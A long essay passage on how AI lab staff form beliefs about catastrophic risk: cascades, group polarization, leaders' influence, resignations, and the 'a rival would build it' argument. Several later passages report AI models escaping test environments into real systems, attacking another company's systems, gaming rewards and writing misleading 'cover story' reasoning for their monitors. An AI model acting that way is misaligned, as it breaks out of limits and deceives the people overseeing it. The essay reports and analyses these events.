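Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that undecided people toss a coin. This gives the worse figure of 25%, because a second post that matches the first may just be the result of a toss. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives a formula that covers both cases. Even in the better case, a thread in which a thousand people agree is only about as reliable as five people who pooled what they knew.

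Having a star researcher post first can make the group less accurate. Suppose her tests are right 71% of the time and everyone else's are right 70% of the time. If the second person's tests give a different result, he copies her because hers are slightly more accurate, whereas he would be undecided if they were equally accurate. Everyone after him copies her too, so the group's conclusion depends on her tests alone. It is wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice the 16% error rate without a star. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of this research, note that judges on the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some US Navy courts still do something similar.

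In this example, copying the star beats the ordinary cascade once she is right more than about 84% of the time, and beats nine people who pool their results once she is right more than about 90% of the time. A researcher earns her reputation by making models work, and her colleagues may then defer to her about the danger as well. Sutskever had helped build some of the most important models, but that doesn't show how much better he was than his colleagues at judging whether AGI would be catastrophic.

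A cascade is also easy to break. In the example, two matching posts justify 84% confidence and later posts add no information, so the hundredth person to agree should be no more confident than the third. One new public result, as informative as a single employee's tests, is enough to make the next person use her own tests again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when private information is right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if there is no public evidence and 0.98 if an average of ten public results appear along the way. A lab that shares test results with all its staff should therefore be less prone to lasting mistakes of this kind than one that restricts them to a few teams.

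Real people copy less readily than people in the model do. Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences in which 20 or 40 people chose in turn, and a cascade formed and held to the end in only 25 of them. When someone broke a cascade, her private information contradicted it 84% of the time. Cascades that reversed went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than careful probabilistic reasoning did. Someone who follows her own signal is a little less accurate herself, but she helps everyone who comes later by adding her information to the thread. Experience doesn't reliably protect people from copying mistakes, though. The 2021 review cites experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed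 other people's wrong choices instead of their own information.

Calvin French-Owen wrote that everything at OpenAI ran on Slack and that he received about ten emails while there. How much of people's reasoning a chat thread hides depends on what they post. A row of thumbs-up reactions is close to the cascade model, because readers see who agreed and in what order but not why. The model no longer applies when each person explains what she tested, since that is closer to pooling results.

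Staff learn more from each other's precise estimates of risk than from yes-or-no answers, because a colleague with a worrying result can raise her estimate slightly and readers can work out that she knows something. The 2021 review shows that choices on a continuous scale usually prevent cascades, but that adding one option to a yes-or-no choice can make matters worse. Suppose that people can post "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe", and that the penalty is the square of the error, which is 1 for the wrong answer and 0.5 for "unsure". Someone whose tests are right 70% of the time expects a penalty of 0.3 if she follows them and 0.25 if she posts "unsure". She therefore posts "unsure" whatever she found, and so does everyone after her. If people at a lab answer every question about catastrophe with "nobody knows", they could be doing so for the same reason, while holding a good deal of private evidence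 that none of them has any reason to reveal.

### Discussion that makes a group more extreme

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, found that groups of management students generally accepted more risk after discussion than their members had accepted on average beforehand. Psychologists had long expected groups to settle near the middle of their members' opinions. Stoner gave the students imaginary dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. In that case, students stated the lowest chance of success that would justify the move. They answered alone, then discussed the dilemmas in groups until they agreed.

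Psychologists at first thought this meant that groups generally favored risk, but on some dilemmas the groups became more cautious. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect wasn't specific to risk. They had French secondary-school students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom the students tended to like, and Americans, whom they tended to dislike. Discussion made the students like de Gaulle more and Americans less. Their answers were also more extreme when they rated both again on their own, which suggests that they had changed their minds. This is group polarization, in which a like-minded group moves further in the direction it already leaned.

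Which way discussion shifts a group's opinion depends on where the group starts. In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop sorted American high-school students into groups by their racial attitudes and had them discuss racial issues. The more prejudiced groups became more prejudiced and the less prejudiced groups became less so. Two teams at the same lab could likewise move apart even when discussing the same model, one becoming more alarmed and the other more reassured.

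Averaging can't explain this. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, including her own:

new opinion of person i = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the group's current opinions, and the w's are the weights that person i gives them, which are never negative and add up to 1. If the highest opinion in the group is 30%, every term in the sum is at most its weight times 30%, so the total can't exceed 30%. By the same argument, it can't fall below the lowest opinion. Each later round starts from opinions inside the original range, so opinions stay in that range however long the group talks.

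The group's average can still move within that range if some people's opinions carry more weight than others'. Take three colleagues at 5%, 10% and 30%, whose average is 15%. If they all weigh the three opinions equally, they all move to 15%. If they all give the third colleague's opinion 80% of the weight and the other two 10% each, they all move to 25.5%. Deference to one person causes this shift, though it looks like polarization. Averaging can't explain why a group whose members carry equal weight shifts its average, or why a group ends up beyond its most extreme member.

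One explanation is that people exchange arguments as well as opinions. For example, everyone at a company might start with a 5% estimate of catastrophe, or odds of 1:19. Three people on one team then each see a different test result that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, which raises each person's odds to 2:19, or about 10%. When they share their results, all three correctly raise their odds to 8:19, or about 30%.

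Three people on another team have each seen a different result that is half as likely if catastrophe is coming. Each enters their meeting with an estimate of about 3% and, after hearing the others' results, leaves with one below 1%. If the two teams met and shared all six results, the results would cancel out and everyone would return to 5%. Each team reasoned correctly from one-sided evidence. A team that tries to make models misbehave will collect many examples of misbehavior, and a team that ships products will collect many launches where nothing went wrong. This is an inference from what the jobs involve, since nobody has published a count of the arguments that circulate on either kind of team.

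The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as somewhat better than average on whatever their group values. On a team that admires taking the risk seriously, an employee who puts it at 15% may think of herself as unusually worried. When she learns that her colleagues also put it at 15%, she has to say 20% to remain unusual. On a team that admires calm, she would move down. This can happen without anyone offering an argument, and in some experiments people shifted after learning only what others had chosen.

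Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that social comparison and the exchange of arguments both contribute to a group's movement towards an extreme, with arguments tending to have the larger effect. This is fairly good news for the labs, because a team that shifts mainly because of arguments has usually learned something, while a shift caused mainly by social comparison would reveal little about AI. An outsider deciding whether to trust such a team's conclusion should find out which arguments it never heard.

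### Secrecy, friends and housemates

People who work elsewhere could supply arguments that lab staff haven't considered, but the staff can't tell them much. French-Owen wrote that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and that OpenAI had several Slack workspaces with different permissions. An employee who has seen an alarming result can discuss it only with colleagues who have access to it, and many of them will have drawn the same conclusion. A friend at a university might know of a harmless explanation, but she never hears about the result. Companies keep secrets for commercial and security reasons, but secrecy can narrow people's opinions even if the company doesn't intend it to.

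In a forum post, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, made the broader argument that long hours among people who are paid the same way damage a researcher's judgment about safety. One commenter replied that an organization's beliefs tend to converge over time, so safety-minded recruits would pull a lab towards caution. Both can be right in DeGroot's model, because a recruit with an unusual opinion shifts her colleagues' average opinion and they shift hers. Which effect is larger depends on how much weight they give one another's opinions, and neither Ellen nor the commenter had data on that. A newcomer among a hundred colleagues probably moves further than they do, unless they give her opinion unusual weight.

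Opinions can also spread between friends and housemates outside work. When the foundation Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. The disclosure doesn't show that living together changed what any of them thought about AI, and they may have become housemates partly because they already agreed.

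In a close social circle, one opinion can easily pass for several. An employee who hears the same argument from her manager, a housemate and someone at a party feels that three people have confirmed it. All three may have got it from the same memo, but she would have to trace where each of them heard it to find out, and people rarely do that. Close ties can also expose her to dissent. A housemate who works at another lab or at a foundation may share doubts that nobody on her team has raised, and she may find it easier to admit her own doubts to him than to her manager.

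AI models are now another possible common source of colleagues' opinions. If ten employees each ask the same model to assess an argument about risk before a meeting, they may arrive with similar opinions that look independent. They might not realize that their opinions share a source, since each consulted the model alone.

A lab could learn how discussion shifts its teams' opinions by having people write down a risk estimate and their reasons before and after a meeting. If everyone ends up near the most senior person's starting figure, deference is the likely cause. If the team moves past its highest or lowest starting figure, the lab could check the written reasons for new arguments. If there are none, and the estimates move back toward the starting figures when people answer again anonymously, the team was probably competing to sound worried or calm.

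## How leaders' statements set the range of acceptable views

In DeGroot's model, a group's opinion moves toward the views of the member the others give the most weight. In a company, that member is often the chief executive, who also controls budgets, promotions and dismissals. Staff have reason to listen when the chief executive talks about risk, both because the chief executive may be better informed and because disagreeing could hurt their careers.

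If a company's leader tells an all-hands meeting that he puts the chance of disaster at 25%, an engineer can say 15% or 40% at lunch without seeming odd. She would probably keep either number to herself if he had called such talk science fiction.

### How staff learn what a leader thinks

Edgar Schein, a psychologist at MIT, argued in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985) that employees learn what leaders really assume mostly by watching what they measure and ask about, how they react in a crisis, where they put money, what they teach and do themselves, and whom they hire, promote and dismiss. He ranked charters and mission statements below all of these, and thought they reinforced a culture only when they matched leaders' behavior. He drew on companies he had advised and didn't run experiments, so his account is more useful for identifying which behaviors to examine than for measuring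 how much each one matters.

A chief executive might tell staff that safety comes first, then open every weekly meeting by asking when the next model will ship. Most employees would conclude that the release date matters more. Anyone with a bad test result would wonder how to raise it without seeming to hold up the release.

Outsiders can see some of this at the AI companies. Amodei talks to Anthropic's staff about the future of AI in monthly "Dario Vision Quests", which, according to The Information, have "more than slight religious overtones". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has tracked experiments per researcher since January 2025, and that the number reached a new high in mid-August 2026. A researcher who knows that her leaders watch this number has a reason to run more experiments and less reason to spend a month on one worrying result. OpenAI also measures danger, and Pachocki (2026)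 wrote in *An Alien Mind* that its evaluations show the company can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehavior.

In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that he thought OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it. He explained that the company doesn't prioritize this because he and his colleagues feel more urgency about AI that improves AI and about automating alignment research. An OpenAI researcher who wants more computing power therefore has an incentive to describe her project as work on one of those two priorities.

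Staff can learn a lot from how leaders react to sudden news. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors that Anthropic had a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out that month. Anthropic had held its chatbot back, by its own account to do safety research. Everyone who worked on the ChatGPT launch could see that a rumor about a rival was enough to bring a release forward by months.

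In summer 2026, OpenAI's leaders sent a more mixed signal. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026). But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Nine days later, Pachocki published his essay calling for "extreme caution". If Schein was right, staff would have paid more attention to the training run than to the essay.

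There is much less evidence on promotion. OpenAI's 2020 pay scale rewarded commitment to the charter, but no public data show whether employees who voice high estimates of risk are promoted faster or slower than their colleagues.

### What the leaders have said

Altman's tone has changed at least twice. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. By 2025 he sounded much more optimistic. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he recalled thinking from the start that AGI would be one of the most exciting and positive things anyone could build, if people could make it a good force in the world. As late as June 2026, he and Pachocki reassured readers that OpenAI's goal wasn't to automate everything,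 in a note that TechRadar covered. Then in early September, Altman and other OpenAI leaders said that AI was speeding into "a scary, uncontrollable phase", as paraphrased by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

Altman's opinion may have changed less than his tone. Even in the cheerful interview, he said the benefits depended on people getting AGI right, and he was talking to a business writer about building a consumer technology company. But an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2025 had probably heard more of that interview's tone than of the 2015 blog post's, and would have had to guess how much he still worried.

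Pachocki described a gap between his own private and public alarm. In an essay, he recalled that in mid-2023 he and a colleague saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up reasoning models. They spent that night at the office thinking about "the sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetimes, and wondering how to alert others. He wrote this three years later, so hindsight may have sharpened the memory. He also called racing ahead at all costs absurd and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

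Pachocki also defended OpenAI's focus on AI that improves itself, writing that this focus is the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that he didn't mean the research community as a whole should speed up. An OpenAI researcher can therefore cite the company's chief scientist to argue that everyone should slow down or to justify working on self-improving AI, but she would find it harder to cite him in support of refusing that work.

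In a long essay published in October 2024, Amodei wrote mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. His 20,000-word essay from January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was mostly about dangers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes a passage in which he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization would struggle to restrain it at all. He also criticized people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way, and argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.

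The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was "narrowing the window of potential actions" and striking down anyone who spoke too plainly. An Anthropic employee who took Amodei's essay as a guide could say at work that AI might ruin civilization, but she would contradict her chief executive if she said the company should therefore stop.

Amodei's own position then changed. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opened by comparing slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September he was calling on the industry to slow down so that researchers had time to build safeguards, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). After Anthropic's stock market debut, he said that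 rapid development and safety don't necessarily conflict, but promised not to speed up training until he had enough confidence in the models' safety. An employee who called for a slowdown in February was disagreeing with Amodei's latest essay at the time, but by October the same view matched his most recent one.

Hassabis has been more consistent. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and at Davos in January 2026 he said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society. Google's AI staff also had Brin's memo about the "final race" and the 60-hour week, so they could cite a leader in support of either caution or speed.

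In 2014, Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, compared building AI to summoning a demon. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, then launched xAI a few months later. Presenting xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would probably turn out well, but that he'd want to be alive to see it even if it didn't. His staff can probably state almost any risk estimate without shocking him, but they may also conclude that the estimate needn't affect what they do.

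At Meta, LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that it was "preposterously ridiculous" to fear AI would take over the world, so a junior researcher who voiced that fear would have had to contradict the company's most famous scientist. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", and a year later, as Nolan noted, senior Meta researchers were among those who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The change in what leaders said may have made signing easier. But Meta had also spent much of 2025 hiring researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who may already have held these views.

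### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, two days after Pachocki's essay appeared. He had moved there from OpenAI partly because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*. He spent only four months of his three years in the industry at Anthropic and most of the rest at OpenAI, so he had much less time to get to know the company he was leaving.

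He explained himself in a thread on X, which Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He wrote that his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were both acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said they were still building it because "many" at OpenAI hadn't taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's people raced despite the stakes because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Some coverage wrongly reported his comment about OpenAI as applying to the whole staff.

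Coxon thought a decision of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thought had become more likely since OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Preventing a global race might take more than that, perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking other lab researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway", or push for different conditions.

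Coxon also said, in a Wall Street Journal passage that Revkin quoted, that many people in the industry now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the approach of self-improving AI. An employee who picks up the word "endgame" from her manager also picks up the assumption that there is a contest to finish, and she may never realize she could question it.

The next day Axios interviewed him for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had left two months before any of his Anthropic stock vested, so he had nothing to gain from inflating that company's value, though he still owned OpenAI stock. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what the pressure would lead it to do later, and he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. He was thus judging it irresponsible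 to take part in the race at all. A reader who thinks the race is unavoidable could accept everything he reported about Anthropic and still reject that judgment.

Within hours, two of Coxon's former colleagues backed him publicly. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a post that called Coxon correct. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and wasn't "clearly on track" to get one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) stressed that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not a company forecast.

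Anthropic's official language was much calmer. In August it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The two estimates are compatible, because Anthropic's covered its own models and Hubinger's included systems that don't exist yet. His number is also less unusual outside the labs than it sounds. Nolan pointed out that in a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers typically also answered 10% when asked about the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from humans losing control of AI. That question had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger was still more pessimistic.

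Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He said they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

If Marks is right, one possible reason is that senior staff have seen more alarming results. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI partly over safety, so its most senior people were already worried when they took their jobs. Leaders may promote people who share their concern, as Schein would expect. Or junior staff may be just as worried but less willing to say so in front of a team leader.

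Anthropic hadn't responded to the resignation when The Next Web published its article the next day. Hubinger still led alignment science there in late November. Other Anthropic employees could conclude that someone can publish a frightening number under their own name and keep their job. They might wonder whether that also applies to someone more junior, or to someone who doesn't add that the company is trying its best.

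### Employees who call executives out of touch

Eleven weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a different relationship between staff and leaders. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem. Others wanted to keep such models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

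The sources gave technical reasons. Models learn by trial and error to earn rewards, and as they become more capable, they get better at cheating for a higher score and show less of their reasoning. Some of the most advanced have written misleading "cover story" reasoning for the humans who monitor them. One researcher said that if companies keep making models smarter until they surpass people, the models will be able to trick their overseers.

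Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Multiple employees of frontier companies felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Mills didn't say how many, or which companies they worked for, so the figure of two dozen may not apply to this complaint.

The companies disputed this account. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Altman had just called Pachocki's proposal for limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

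Marks and these employees can both be right, because he was writing about how worried senior people are, while employees may judge an executive by what he approves. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% can still approve the next training run, and a researcher who has just watched a model deceive its monitors will probably care more about that approval than about the estimate. "Senior" may also refer to different people in the two accounts. A senior alignment researcher reads test results every day, but an executive preparing a stock market listing may not.

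Coxon's thread suggests another explanation. If executives soften what they say to the press, their own staff hear the softened version too, because most employees in a company of several thousand people hear the chief executive mainly through interviews, essays and large meetings. A leader could be privately frightened and still sound complacent to his employees. They would then be less likely to bring him bad news, because they would expect him not to want it.

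### Whether staff follow their leaders

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, doubts that leaders have much power over what staff believe. In an online discussion, someone asked how the heads of AI labs could keep warning of extinction while most of their employees didn't take them seriously, and whether a taboo stopped colleagues from discussing it. Gao thought this was normal and didn't need a taboo to explain it. He suggested that the average Amazon employee has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones, and that most people see their work as just a job and care about the pay, whether they enjoy the work, and their families. He also thought that any company with more than about ten people has to work constantly to maintain a culture. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and groups of recruits brought habits from Google or Amazon.

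Coxon, who was far more alarmed, similarly wrote that many at OpenAI hadn't internalized the stakes. Altman had been talking about extinction on and off since 2015, and these employees had apparently heard him and carried on as before. This seriously challenges the idea that staff simply absorb a leader's beliefs, but it is easier to reconcile with Schein's view that a leader's words have little effect unless the leader's other behavior supports them.

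Another participant objected that indifference wasn't normal for OpenAI, which had once employed many people with strong views about the risks. Gao had said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that those who care a lot often become stressed and leave. If so, leaders shape opinion partly by influencing who joins and who leaves. Fast growth makes this easier. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, seven out of eight employees will have joined within the past three years.

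Coxon moved to Anthropic partly because of the reputation it had gained from its leaders talking about safety for years. He was already worried when he arrived. If enough people like him make the same move, that alone could produce the difference he described between the two workforces.

Staff can also change what leaders do. Curi reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticized. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. Axios reported that in September the New York legislator Alex Bores had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. By early October the company had backed, at the last moment, a California bill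 requiring independent audits.

The researchers have influence because they are hard to replace. Competition for the best of them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation if they want to keep top talent. Only a small group has this leverage, and an engineer with ordinary skills who criticized the same political group would have had less effect.

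OpenAI gave Curi a different explanation, that its policy positions come from what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies said that executives were also responding to a political backlash, and that some had decided they would rather help write regulation if it was coming. Brockman could have dropped the donation for any of these reasons without changing his mind about AI. Curi took OpenAI's dismissal of the three employees on October 1 as a sign that it would tolerate only limited dissent, although the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, not of disagreeing.

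The order of events in 2026 also somewhat supports the idea that leaders follow their staff. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter before Pachocki published his essay, and Hubinger and Marks posted their warnings before Amodei called for a slowdown. Later in September, Hubinger quoted Amodei's new essay on X, so by then each had publicly reinforced the other. But the break-ins became public shortly before the letter did, so leaders and staff may have reacted to the same news at different speeds. Amodei had also published a 20,000-word warning in January, well before any of these events.

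Recruitment and resignations probably explain more of the difference in belief between companies than leaders' speeches do. Leaders more obviously affect what people can comfortably say and which projects get computing power, though star researchers can push back on both. Some people are both leaders and star researchers. Pachocki, for example, signed the July letter alongside rank-and-file employees, and six weeks later he wrote the essay that his chief executive publicly recommended.

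## The argument that a less careful rival would build it instead

An engineer can put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and spend her days making models more capable without contradicting herself, if she believes that stopping would let a less careful company take the lead. People can accept this argument without being at all optimistic about the technology. Altman made a version of it half a year before OpenAI's launch, and Anthropic wrote one into its safety policy in 2026.

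### From "someone other than Google" to the "race to the top"

In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, along with others that show how sure the founders were of their own motives. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told the new team that "we have right on our side". Ten weeks later he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. He also told Greg Brockman to offer recruits more money. OpenAI had already raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch to fend off DeepMind's counteroffers.

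In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". But it also promised to help a careful rival that came close to building AGI first, conceding that someone else might be careful enough. Altman (2026) left that promise out of *Our principles*, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman does foresee periods of working with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, and the old charter was still on the company's website in June.

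Anthropic's founders turned the argument against OpenAI. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei didn't get along. *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, reports that Amodei has long feared Altman will end up controlling the strongest AI. Some of his staff joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's online handle.

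In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) gives the fullest early account of how Anthropic's staff use the argument. He spent several weeks at the company when it had 160 employees. One predicted a 20% chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade, and another said worry kept him awake. Roose asked Amodei why they didn't just stop. Amodei replied that researchers can't study the dangers of advanced models without building some, and that the discoveries that make models dangerous often help to make them safe. He also argued, as a thought experiment, that if "everyone of good conscience" refused to build AI, only people who ignored such scruples would be left to do it.

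Roose found the thought experiment less convincing than the other two reasons, partly because it assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure as competition intensifies. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told him that a developer who truly believed language models posed an existential risk should stop building more advanced ones.

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, hoped for "a safety race" in which companies would compete to have the safest model. In announcing a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) used its own phrase, a "race to the top", for a situation where companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. The old version committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that commitment.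 In it, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

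### When the argument holds

Whether the argument works depends on how much a person's work helps her company to lead, how much more dangerous a rival's lead would be, and how much risk the extra competition adds. Leading here means building the decisive system first. The work lowers the total risk only if

rise in our chance of leading × (risk if the rival leads − risk if we lead) > risk added by a faster race

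Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the rival leads and 10% if we do, and our work raises our chance of leading by 4 percentage points. That lowers the risk by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points. But if our work also makes everyone hurry, which adds 0.5 points of risk, we have made catastrophe 0.3 points more likely, even though we are the more careful company.

Different numbers can reverse the result:

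| Risk if rival leads | Risk if we lead | Rise in our chance of leading | Gain | Cost of faster race | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 4 points | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 points higher |
| 30% | 10% | 4 points | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 points lower |
| 15% | 10% | 20 points | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 points lower |
| 15% | 10% | 4 points | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 points lower |
| 15% | 14% | 20 points | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 points higher |

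If a whole company's effort raises its chance of leading by 4 percentage points but adds 0.5 points of risk by intensifying the race, the work does good only if the rival is more than 12.5 points more dangerous than the company. One engineer among 5,000 has far less effect on both her company's chance of leading and the race. If both effects shrink by the same proportion, the threshold is still 12.5 points.

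Nobody has measured the harm of a faster race, and it is easy to overlook. Amodei's thought experiment leaves it out. If everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, the people who remained would be less careful, but there would also be fewer of them, and they would probably take longer. The rush to launch ChatGPT suggests that the harm can be real, since Anthropic had sped up a rival without releasing anything.

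A company's estimate of its own risk is partly a forecast of how it will behave under pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, had doubts about how well it would. He had joined in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, where he worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In a letter to colleagues that he also posted on X, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* quotes him as saying that he saw this within the organization, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself, and Gizmodo noted that he was proud of his safety work.

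Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and it is hard to know whether Sharma meant competition, money or something else. But he was well placed to notice if Anthropic was becoming less careful. In the example, if pressure raised Anthropic's risk from 10% to 14%, a 4-point rise in its chance of leading would reduce the overall risk by only 0.04 points.

A company also needs time to act on its caution, and one that beats a careless rival by only two weeks may have to behave much as the rival would have. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development as needed when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safety when all of them have strong protections. It makes no such promise for a close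 race against a careless rival, which is the case the argument is about.

Even when the condition holds, the remaining risk can be far too high. In the example, 10% of futures still end in catastrophe if the careful company leads. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

### Several companies, each the most careful

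Hagy (2023) reported that by 2023 Musk and Altman, once partners against Google, were racing each other to build a superintelligence aligned with human interests. OpenAI also shares one of Amodei's reasons for building advanced models. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

If the staff of five companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least four of the groups are wrong. Anthropic's reputation doesn't show which group is right. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Their view may reflect how capable its models are as much as how carelessly it builds them, and Adler was describing the opinions of people he knows, not survey results.

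The argument can hold even for a company that isn't the most careful. Employees of the second most careful of five companies can truthfully say that theirs is safer than three others. But they need to know which company theirs would displace. If their work mostly takes the lead away from the safest company, it increases risk, even before counting the harm from the race itself.

The argument has a further problem if every company acts on it at once. Suppose the staff of three companies all believe the second row of the table, which puts the risk at 10% if their own company leads and 30% if a rival does. Each group concludes that speeding up will lower the total risk by 0.3 points. Each calculates correctly but assumes that the others' speed will stay the same. If all three speed up equally, no company's chance of leading rises, because the three chances can't add up to more than 100%. The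 total risk instead rises by 1.5 points if each company's speeding up adds 0.5.

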